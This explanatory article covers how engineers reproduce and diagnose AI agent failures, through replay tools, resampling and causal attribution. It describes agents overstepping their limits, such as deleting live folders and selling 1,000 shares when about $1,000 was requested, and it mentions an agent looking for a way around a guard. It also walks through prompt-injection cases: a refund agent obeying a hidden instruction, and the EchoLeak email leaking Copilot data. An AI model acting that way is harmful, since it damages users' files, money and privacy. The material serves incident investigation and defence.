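Statisticians divide a predictor's error into bias, the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance, the scatter of the attempts around their average. If the right answer is C, a model that always answers B has only bias, while a model whose answers vary among A, B and D also has variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to AI models in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

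variance / (bias² + variance)

In their coding experiment, agents tried to fix reported problems in software projects, and unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) marked the results. For one test that passes with probability p, the parts are

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

and they add up to 1 − p, the test's failure rate. The variance share is therefore simply p. Over many tests, it equals one minus the chance that a failed test fails again on another run. So the erratic agent has a variance share of 90% and the steady agent has 0%, if each task is marked by a single test.

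A rare failure counts almost entirely as variance on this measure. A test that fails on one run in a hundred has a variance share of 99%, even if the same flaw in the model causes every failure. A failure with a high variance share will be hard to reproduce, but it may still have a stable cause.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests included 500 coding tasks, each run 30 times, and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. In every setting, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the team also compared runs of the same task. Runs longer than the median for their task had a clearly higher variance share than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

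Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained tiny models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding and the relation with intelligence inconsistent.

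If the length result holds, failures on long tasks will be harder to reproduce than failures on short ones. In the multiple-choice tests, though, the team also changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so part of the variance came from different inputs. The coding experiment is closer to rerunning a failed task.

Users of the forum LessWrong strongly criticized the paper, mostly because it also drew conclusions about whether future AI systems will pursue harmful goals. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, though it hardly ever errs and might still pursue goals of its own. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author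 of the paper, replied that such a model would still be preferable because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next. In another reply, the team accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

RobertM also accuses the paper of selective emphasis, since the variance share stayed level or fell with model size in most of its experiments. Sohl-Dickstein counts the results differently and sees a rise in two of three settings. One is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, which doesn't show whether an agent's failures repeat. The other is the experiment with tiny models. The evidence that larger models fail less consistently is therefore weak.

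*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the length result, arguing that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the answer choices than a short one. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This is a good objection to the claim that reasoning at length makes models incoherent. It matters less for debugging, because the failures are equally hard to reproduce whether the model or the question causes them.

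### How many failures repeat

Published counts from three of the 2026 benchmarks allow a rough calculation of how often a failed run would fail again. If the agent were completely erratic, with the same failure rate on every task, the last column would match the middle one.

| Agent and benchmark | Runs that failed | Chance that a failed run fails again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 54% | at least 60% |
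| GPT-6 Astra, *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 42% | at least 70% |
| gemini-3.5-flash, *AeroCopilotBench* | 41% | 58% to 79% |
| qwen3.7-max, *AeroCopilotBench* | 41% | 80% to 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *ORAgentBench* | 66% to 77% | 84% to 87% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra follows from its success rate of 58.3% and its pass^20 of 46.9%. The chance that one run of a task fails and the next passes is the average of p minus the average of p². This can't be more than the average of p minus pass^20, which is 11.4%. Since 41.7% of all runs fail, fewer than three failures in ten would turn into a pass on the next attempt. (The estimate allows for the limited number of runs.)

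Most failures on these benchmarks repeat, normally within a few reruns, but many don't happen on every run. GPT-5.2 failed 77 tasks all 20 times, but those tasks account for only about 28% of its failures. The rest came from tasks it sometimes solved, which it failed about half the time.

An engineer who reruns a failed task may also see it fail again for a different reason. *AeroCopilotBench* checked whether a model that left out a step on a failed run had carried out that step on either of the other two runs of the same task. It had done so in 44% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, and in more than half for ten of the 12 models.

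These figures cover frequent failures to finish a task and provide little evidence about rare, destructive ones. If an agent takes a harmful action on 1% of runs, that action usually won't appear in twenty runs. Even if it did, a benchmark that checks only whether the agent finished its task could fail to record it.

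## Recording a run and playing it back

An engineer who can't make a rare failure happen again can still reproduce the run in which it happened, if someone recorded it. A replay reruns the agent's steps but takes the model's outputs and the tools' results from the recording instead of calling the model and tools again. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs then appears in every replay of the recorded run. Programmers already used this technique on ordinary software.

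### How rr replays an ordinary program

The debugger rr began at Mozilla as a tool for working on the Firefox browser. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. A program that starts with the same memory and receives the same inputs will do the same thing. Differences between runs come from outside the program, such as from the clock, a network message or the moment when the operating system interrupts it.

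rr therefore draws a boundary between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system, and logs everything that crosses it into the program. This mainly means the result of each system call (a request to the kernel, such as reading a file) and the exact point at which each interruption arrived.

Suppose a program crashes whenever it reads the clock in the last second of a minute. During recording, the clock returns 12:04:59 and rr logs that value. During replay, the program executes its instructions again until it reads the clock. rr then skips the actual read and writes 12:04:59 into the program's memory, so the program crashes again whatever the real time is.

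rr also skips the program's effects on the outside world. It performs no file operations during replay and only restores the results that the program originally received, so replaying a program that deleted a folder deletes nothing. On programs that do little in parallel, O'Callahan and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than a factor of two. Highly parallel programs suffer much more, because rr runs only one thread at a time.

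### Replaying an agent with agrepl

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same method to agents. The code around the model, which assembles prompts, reads replies and calls tools, is largely deterministic, but the model call is not. Shah therefore logs the model's output as an outside input, much as rr logs the time. This puts the model, which makes the agent's decisions, outside the boundary, so the replay never runs it.

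A small tool called agrepl, which Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, introduced, works as follows.

1. The developer starts the agent through agrepl, with a command such as `agrepl record -- python agent.py`. agrepl's *Getting Started* explains that this launches a proxy, a program that relays all web traffic between the agent and the services it uses. The agent's process trusts the proxy's certificate, so the proxy can read encrypted traffic too.

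2. The proxy saves each request and response, including those to and from the model, in a folder on the developer's machine.

3. The developer enters `agrepl replay run-001 -- python agent.py`. The agent's code runs again without network access. For each request it makes, agrepl computes a key, finds the stored response with the same key and returns it. agrepl's documentation calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution".

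4. A further command compares two recorded runs. It separates meaningful differences from noise in the HTTP headers, the technical details attached to each web message.

Mudasiru replayed runs of five workloads 250 times in total, and every replay was faithful to the original. The median step took 98.3% less time because the agent did not have to wait for a live service.

The player finds each recorded response by matching the content of the request, because the order of requests can change between runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that reads an insurance policy before a submission instead of after it. A player that returned responses in their original order would give the agent the wrong document, and the test would fail even though the agent had made no mistake.

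agrepl's boundary is the network, so it misses whatever an agent does on the local disk. If a developer had recorded the September deletion with agrepl, a replay would return the model's stored reply, and the agent's code would presumably run the deletion script again for real. An engineer would have to do this on a disposable machine, with the disk restored to its earlier state. Without the restored disk, the first folder listing would differ from the original, and the agent's next request would no longer match anything in storage.

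*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out what is required to guarantee exact replay. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, and the code around the model must be deterministic, though the model doesn't have to be. The record must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. Before returning a stored result, the replay system must also check that the request and its place in the run match the record.

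### What counts as the same run

A replay can look faithful and still differ in something nobody checked. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as music, email and phone messaging. They reran the recorded code without calling a model. They counted a replay as a match if it printed the same text, made the same database changes, and received the same verdict and test counts from the benchmark's checker.

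With the settings declared in the original records, 42 of the 71 runs matched. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings were superficial. In 25 of them, the first difference was in text about when a login credential expires. Of those 25 runs, 24 still reached the same database contents and verdict, and one didn't finish. The other four mismatched runs printed the right text and received the right verdict but left different data behind.

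Even replays that passed every check could differ. Liu and Lu took two replays of one run that matched on every check and sent the same password-reset request in each. The replies were identical, but the databases now held different reset codes because the two random number generators had reached different positions. In a related test, an old login credential still worked after a logout in one replay but not in the other, so a playlist could be added in only one of them. An investigator who wants to continue from a replayed state, instead of just watching it, also needs to restore hidden details like these.

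### What to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the causes that each kind of record could reveal. The table combines this list with what a replay needs.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, including the developer's hidden instructions | Look for a vague, conflicting or malicious instruction |
| Tool definitions and versions | Check which actions the agent could take and whether a tool's description was misleading |
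| Exact model version | Question the same model again, and group incidents that involve it |
| Sampling settings | Draw from the same probabilities; with the random generator's state, repeat the same draws |
| Model outputs, with visible reasoning | Replay the run without the model and find the first harmful choice |
| Tool results and errors | Tell a bad decision from a reasonable response to bad information |
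| Files and databases before, during and after | Restore the starting point and measure the damage |
| Times and order of events | Match the run to other logs, and find timeouts or edits by other people |

A proxy captures most of the prompt, the tool definitions and the replies without extra work, because they travel over the network. It can't capture instructions that the provider adds on its own servers, and someone has to copy files and databases separately.

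Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the record. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, points out that a doctored log looks exactly like a genuine one unless the recorder seals it cryptographically. *Reproducible agent trajectory* argues that replaying a coding agent's recorded actions can also show whether they lead to the code it submitted, which would expose a record that someone made up afterwards.

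### What a recorded replay can and can't answer

A replay lets an engineer stop at any step, read the exact prompt and inspect the code around the model, so it can show whether that code was at fault. Suppose the model generated a request to delete the folder `mirror/old`, but a bug in the program shortened this to `mirror`. Every replay would feed in the same correct request and produce the same wrong deletion, so the engineer could find and fix the bug as in any ordinary program.

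Playback can also show whether a new guard would have stopped the recorded action. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes most steps of a run from storage but executes chosen steps live with new code. It tests this on six constructed incidents, including the deletion of a production file and an agent that sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. Each test sends the model's stored request to the real tool and passes only if the tool refuses it. All six tests failed on the original tools and passed on the guarded ones. If the tool's result also came from storage, the guard would never run and the test couldn't show whether it works.

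Such a test covers only the recorded request. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the guarded tools to see which their tests would catch. The tests caught 51, and none of the missed changes let the recorded action through. But 110 of the missed changes were undetectable with these recordings, because they did not change the guard's decision on the one recorded input. A guard that blocks September's deletion script could miss a similar script that uses a different command. The six incidents were also simple and used simulated models, and the researchers wrote the guards and tests together.

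A replay can't show what the agent would do after the guard refused. The agent would receive an error message that was not part of the original run, and might then ask the developer for help or look for a way around the guard. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), which uses replay to compare rules for an agent, excludes any change that would need a model response nobody recorded.

Changing the prompt causes the same problem. The agrepl web page *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay* advertises that users can "tweak prompts" and retest them offline, but the stored replies answer the old prompt. If agrepl still returned them, the new wording would go untested. If the changed request no longer matched the recorded one, agrepl would have no reply to return. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise: a live model responds to the new prompt, and only the tool results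 come from storage. This works until the agent makes a tool call that was not in the original run.

A recorded replay also doesn't explain why the model chose an action. The model's visible reasoning may offer clues, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Replay repeats the stored choice every time, whether the model had a 90% chance of making it or a one-in-a-million chance. To estimate that chance, investigators have to restore the run to just before the choice and have the model generate a new continuation many times, which is called resampling.

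### Replaying with the same random draws

Engineers often want to know whether a different prompt would have prevented a particular failure. A new run with the new prompt changes the random draws as well as the prompt. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues keep the draws fixed by using the Gumbel-max rule for sampling (*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, 2024).

For each token t that the model could write next, the computer draws a random number uₜ, the noise, from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. It adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability pₜ and chooses the token with the highest total:

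chosen token = the t with the largest ln pₜ + uₜ

Over many draws, this rule selects each token with exactly its probability under pₜ, so it doesn't change the agent's behaviour on average. But it separates the model's probabilities, pₜ, from the randomness of one run, uₜ, which lets an investigator change pₜ while keeping uₜ fixed.

Take the earlier agent that could begin its next command with "copy", "ask" or "delete". Suppose the noise on the failed run was 0.10, 0.50 and 2.60. The engineer tries a mild warning and a strong one in the prompt, which change the probabilities as shown. (The noise and the new probabilities are invented.)

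| Token | Noise | Original: probability, total | Mild warning: probability, total | Strong warning: probability, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 0.10 | 66.5%, −0.31 | 64%, −0.35 | 60%, **−0.41** |
| ask | 0.50 | 24.5%, −0.91 | 30%, −0.70 | 37%, −0.49 |
| delete | 2.60 | 9.0%, **0.19** | 6%, **−0.21** | 3%, −0.91 |

The agent chose "delete" on the original run because of an unusually high noise value. With the same noise, it would still have chosen "delete" after the mild warning but would have chosen "copy" after the strong one. One fresh run with each warning would probably not have revealed this difference, since the agent avoids "delete" at least 94% of the time with either warning.

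To restart a text partway through, the software that runs the model must store the random generator's state for each token, which takes little space. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because an investigator who restarts at the fortieth token would get the first random number again instead of the fortieth.

The answer also depends on the sampling rule. Under the method described earlier, which gives each token its own part of the range from 0 to 1, a draw of 0.92 selects "delete" at the original probabilities. After the mild warning, "delete" occupies only the part above 0.94, so the same draw selects "ask". This method and the Gumbel method give the agent the same probabilities but different results for this run. A Gumbel result therefore describes a real run only if the service sampled that way.

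Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel rule because it tends to preserve the original choice. Another token can replace the original only if it has become more likely relative to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose. A harmful choice will therefore survive a change of prompt more often in these replays than in fresh runs, and an engineer who used the replays to estimate the new failure rate would overestimate it.

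The method weakens once the texts diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the plots soon diverged. Lyra lost the love of her crew and family, while Maeve was reunited with a lost sailor. In a larger test on 2,000 questions, though, texts regenerated with the old noise stayed closer to the originals than texts with new noise.

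The stored noise is tied to positions in the text. If the new version adds a word, the noise that helped choose a verb may now apply to the noun before it, and from then on the stored noise is hardly better than fresh noise. In an agent, the new text may also lead to a tool call with no recorded result. Shah leaves shared noise for later work because it is hard to apply once the contexts differ.

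If nobody stored the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer noise values that would have produced the observed text. Many sets of values fit the same text, so the investigator gets a range of possible answers. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, which makes it practical mainly for open models.

### Why a past state may be out of reach

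A recorded replay still works after the provider has retired or changed the model, because it never calls the model. Resampling or trying new prompts requires the original model. *NovaFabric* calls running the agent again after the provider has replaced the model "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

Some providers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The customer can still replay the run, because the program around the model also received only the summary. But the customer may be unable to reconstruct everything the model was working from at a given step.

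Outside systems may also have changed. A saved web page can replace the original as long as the agent only reads it, but if the agent now fills in a form on that page, the investigator needs the website's database as it was during the original run.

The failure may also have destroyed the evidence, as when the September deletion reached the project's Git history. agrepl writes its recordings to a folder called `.agent-replay`, apparently inside the directory where the developer starts the agent. A script that emptied that directory would delete the recording too. Developers are better off keeping recordings somewhere the agent can't write. After an incident, they should copy the disk before repairing anything.

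Providers delete their own copies too. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A company that discovers damage after six weeks may find that the provider no longer has the records.

### What investigators ask for and what the law requires

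Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in an incident report and what developers should keep in case an investigator asks. A report should include the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and seed, a description of the tools, and logs without private data. Developers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. They should keep logs longer when an agent handles risky work, such as financial decisions. For serious incidents, the researchers also want investigators to have access to the same model version in the same runtime environment.

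In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal private data. From the public information, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The full logs and reasoning, which are not public, might settle this, and the two explanations could require different repairs.

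Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. They don't have to be complete enough for replay, so a system could probably comply without storing every model output and tool result.

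Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner in the most serious cases. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for agents because a hurried update to the model or its prompt can make the original failure rate impossible to measure.

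These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers Article 12 directly. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the sections that define those systems are also postponed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In practice, the reporting duty therefore seems to start on the same dates.

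A coding agent that deletes a developer's files would usually fall outside both articles, because general programming is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code of practice for those providers, which calls for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable".

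## Finding the decisive step by running it again many times

When an agent does damage, it has often decided on the harmful action before the step that carries it out. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves the company at the refund call, but the agent decided to pay in the step before.

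Recorded replay can't show which of these steps made the refund likely. An engineer or a model can read the transcript and judge where the run went wrong. Alternatively, the engineer can resample from different steps and count how often the refund still happens.

### How well readers find the error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the decisive error in a failed run by reading the run. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, three experts marked the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The labeling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

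The best methods using GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The step figure averages results from short and long transcripts, with and without the correct answer to the task. Picking a step at random would score 11.6%, averaged the same way. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

Newer methods do much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model on more than 2,000 automatically labelled failed runs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a network to recognise the decisive step from a language model's internal activity as it reads the transcript. *BLADE*, by Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), checks whether each step properly used the information from earlier steps. *DeFA*, by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), maps which steps relied on which, then uses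 a model to trace the failure to its source.

AgentRx is Microsoft's program for finding the first unrecoverable error in a run. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, have expanded its set of annotated failures from 115 to 170. The program writes checks for each run, such as whether the number of T-shirts an agent reports matches the number in the tool's reply. A model then uses the list of failed checks to choose the step where the error occurred. Accuracy ranged from 36.4% on long web tasks to 82.5% on cloud-service incidents. But the incident transcripts had a median of only three steps, and a model without the checks scored 80.2% on them. The checks helped more on τ-bench's retail tasks, where they raised accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%.

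Better models account for part of the progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked current models to identify the faulty step in what appears to be half of the Who&When cases.

| Method | Short transcripts | Long transcripts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 20% | 8% | 14% |
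| AgenTracer, as listed by Jin and colleagues | 37% | 21% | – |
| AgentRx, as run by Deng and colleagues | – | – | 36% to 40% |
| ReCast, Jin and colleagues | 45% | 33% | 42% |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly, Zheng and colleagues | 46% | 39% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly, Zheng and colleagues | 52% | 36% | – |
| BLADE, Guo and colleagues | 54% | 31% | 47% |
| DeFA, Deng and colleagues | – | – | 53% |

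DeFA picks the wrong step in nearly half of all cases, even though its 52.7% accuracy appears to be the highest published for the whole benchmark.

Scores are far higher on Who&When Pro, a successor in which researchers plant an error at a known step. ReCast reached 91.4% after training on part of the same benchmark. But some planted errors can be identified without working out what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in 99.7% of one group of runs, the planted error was the last step with visible reasoning. Guo and colleagues found a progress log that revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and removed it before testing.

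Another weakness of the original benchmark's labels is that experts chose them by reading the log, although the definition of a decisive error depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite an earlier study of 150 runs, in which agents often failed to verify results even in successful runs. A reader who sees an agent skip a check and then fail may blame the skipped check, even if the agent usually skips it without harm.

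### Changing one step and running forward

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, tests a suspected step by changing it and running the agent again from there. It treats the run as a structural causal model, in which a fixed mechanism, possibly with some chance in it, produces each event from earlier ones. In the notation used so far, a run is

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here oₖ is the tool's result at step k, and the outcome y is a score between 0 and 1 from a function that the engineer supplies. For the refund agent, y could be 1 if the agent paid and 0 if it didn't.

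An intervention changes one of these elements and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. The program offers five interventions.

| Intervention at step k | What changes | What an engineer could test on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the model draws its action again | Whether it would usually decide to pay |
| Action | The engineer chooses the action | Whether asking a manager would have prevented the refund |
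| Observation | The tool's result | Whether it would have paid if the order had been marked as undelivered |
| Context | The earlier messages | Whether it would have paid without the hidden instruction |
| Policy | A different model takes over | Whether another model would also have paid |

Changing the context can reveal causes that a reader would probably miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a model's reasoning contained a false claim. When the researchers moved the same words into a user message, a tool message or the model's memory, models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Since the wording was identical, the claim's apparent source made the difference.

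Editing the context doesn't undo the agent's changes to its environment, though. If an agent has deleted a folder, an engineer can remove the deletion from its messages, but the folder is still missing. The agent then continues from messages and files that could never have occurred together.

To find the decisive step, Shah uses the resampling intervention. For each step k, the program keeps the recorded actions before k, lets the model draw step k again, and runs forward K times. If x of these continuations fail, the estimated failure rate is p̂ = x/K, and the shift from the observed run is the difference between p̂ and the recorded outcome of 1. The program gives a Wilson interval for the failure rate:

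[p̂ + z²/2K ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/K + z²/4K²)] / (1 + z²/K)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This formula still gives a sensible range when every continuation fails. The interval for the shift comes from the bootstrap, a method that draws many artificial samples from the K results and measures how much the shift varies among them.

### Why redrawing an early step can mislead

Suppose a simplified refund agent has three steps and obeys the hidden instruction on 30% of runs. Once it has decided to pay, it always does. An engineer has a transcript that ended in a refund, and redraws each step 100 times. (The numbers are invented.)

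| Step redrawn | Refunds in 100 continuations | 95% interval for the failure rate | Shift from the observed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 31 | 23% to 41% | −69 points |
| 2. Decide whether to pay | 28 | 20% to 37% | −72 points |
| 3. Pay or decline | 100 | 96% to 100% | 0 |

Redrawing the lookup seems to prevent most refunds, even though the lookup has nothing to do with the refund. This happens because the agent also makes a new decision at step 2, and it declines about 70% of the time. Redrawing any step before the decision would produce roughly the same shift in outcomes, so the size of the shift can't identify the decisive step.

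Shah chooses the latest step at which redrawing the agent's action still changes the outcome, meaning that the interval for the shift excludes zero. Here that is step 2, after which nothing the agent might do differently would rescue the run.

AgenTracer's automatic labels may have the problem that this rule avoids. To label a failed run, the program starts at the first step, replaces the action with a corrected one from a model that knows the right answer, and reruns the rest. It moves through the steps in order and stops at the first one where the new run succeeds. The published procedure tries each correction only once. On the refund agent, replacing the lookup at step 1 with an equally good one would lead to a success 70% of the time, and the program would then label the original lookup as the decisive error.

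The latest-step rule has its own weakness, because the step it selects depends on how many continuations the engineer can run. Suppose that at step 3 the agent backs out of a refund 10% of the time. Redrawing step 3 now gives about 90 refunds in 100, a shift of 10 points with an interval of roughly 5 to 16. That interval excludes zero, so the rule selects step 3. With only ten continuations and nine refunds, the interval would include zero and the rule would select step 2.

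Comparing the failure rates at consecutive steps is more informative. In this version, the rate is 27% before the agent decides, 90% after it decides to pay, and 100% after it pays. The recorded decision raised the rate by 63 points and the payment raised it by 10. An engineer who looks for the largest rise will identify the decision as the decisive step, regardless of the number of continuations, as long as the estimates are reasonably precise.

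Resampling also misses a bad decision that the agent makes almost every time. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction on 99% of runs, about 99% of reruns from any step would still end in a refund. No step would show a clear shift, although the decision at step 2 would be just as wrong. Resampling finds triggers, the choices that could easily have gone another way. To find a standing condition, the engineer has to change the run, for example by removing the hidden instruction or forcing the agent to ask a manager.

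The latest-step rule can also disagree with the Who&When definition when both work as intended. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 5 and has a last chance to notice at step 20, when it compares the date with an invoice. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step would be step 5, where the error began. Under Shah's rule, it would be step 20 if redrawing that step sometimes makes the run succeed. An engineer would need to know about step 5 to prevent the misreading and about step 20 to add a last check.

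### Sharing responsibility between two steps

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose an agent loses live files only if it chooses the wrong folder and also skips a trial run that would have listed the files. It makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently, and it made both on the recorded run. When the engineer reruns the agent, the failure rate depends on which recorded choices the engineer keeps and which the agent makes again.

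| Recorded choices kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Wrong folder | 30% |
| Skipped trial run | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Together, the two mistakes raise the failure rate by 91 points, from 9% to 100%. If an engineer keeps one mistake and redraws the other choice, the rate falls from 100% to 30%. By this test, each mistake accounts for 70 points, and the total of 140 is far too high. If the engineer instead starts with both choices redrawn and restores one mistake, the rate rises from 9% to 30%. Each mistake then accounts for 21 points, and the total of 42 is too low. Under the latest-step rule, the engineer would blame only the skipped trial run, because it came second.

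The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, averages over the orders in which the engineer could restore the recorded choices. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the agent keeps the recorded choices in the set S and redraws the others. The share of the wrong folder is

φ = ½[v(folder) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(trial run)]

= ½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455

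The skipped trial run gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91, the whole increase.

Shah tested the program on an artificial case with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and nearly zero for the third step. The unrounded shares added up to 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91.

Even with an equal split, an engineer needs to repair only one of the two steps. The files are safe if the agent always chooses the right folder or always does the trial run.

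The number of possible sets of recorded choices grows quickly with the length of the run and exceeds a trillion at 40 steps, so the program samples random orders of the steps and pairs each one with its reverse. It also has to keep some late actions after redrawing earlier ones. In a real run this can produce impossible commands, such as deleting a folder that the agent never created in the new version. The failure rate then partly reflects how the tools handle those commands.

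### Whether a cause produced one particular failure

A company that has lost money may want to know whether the hidden instruction caused this particular refund. Suppose the agent issues an unjustified refund on 30% of runs with the instruction and on 6% of otherwise identical runs without it. Most of the unjustified refunds on runs with the instruction probably happened because of it, but some would have happened anyway.

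The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines the probability of necessity as the probability that a failure would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the failure occurred. If p₁ is the failure rate with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, then

probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = (0.30 − 0.06)/0.30 = 80%

In 1,000 runs with the instruction, the agent issues 300 refunds. About 60 of them would have happened anyway, and the other 240 depended on the instruction. If nothing else distinguishes the company's refund from the rest, the chance that it depended on the instruction is 240 in 300.

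This formula assumes monotonicity, meaning that the instruction never prevents a refund that would otherwise have happened. This could be false, because an obvious attempt at manipulation might make the agent more suspicious on some runs. Some of the 60 refunds that happen without the instruction would then disappear when it is present, so fewer than 60 of the 300 refunds with the instruction would have happened anyway. The true probability would be between 80% and 100%.

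More reruns can make the estimates of p₁ and p₀ more precise, but they can't show whether monotonicity holds, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the instruction. Replaying the original random draws, as Chatzi and colleagues propose, gives an answer for a single run, but it depends on the sampling rule.

A high probability of necessity also doesn't mean the cause is dangerous. If the agent paid a refund on 1% of runs with the instruction and never without it, the instruction would be necessary for every refund but rarely produce one. An engineer deciding what to repair should also look at the difference p₁ − p₀, which is 24 percentage points in the first example and one in the second.

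### Limits and costs

Shah validated the program only on synthetic cases with known answers. Besides the shared failure, Shah tested a three-step case, and the program found its decisive middle step. The refund agent was a demonstration with simulated tools. Shah cites the 14% figure from Who&When as evidence that reading transcripts is unreliable, but reports no score for Causal Agent Replay on that benchmark, so it is unclear whether the method finds the decisive step in real transcripts more often than today's best readers.

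The results also depend on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of the model. They restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and storing and restoring it removed all the differences.

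An engineer who only compares restored copies with each other would miss this error. Agreement between copies can also be a bad sign when the engineer is estimating a failure rate. If all 100 continuations share the same random numbers for tool failures, they all encounter the same failures, and the interval around the estimate will be too narrow.

Reruns usually have to use simulated tools, because investigating one refund with the real tool could mean issuing 100 more. Shah's program does not cover real tools with side effects. With simulated tools, the estimated failure rate applies to the simulated setting, and it may be wrong for the real one if the real tool would have returned an error or asked for confirmation.

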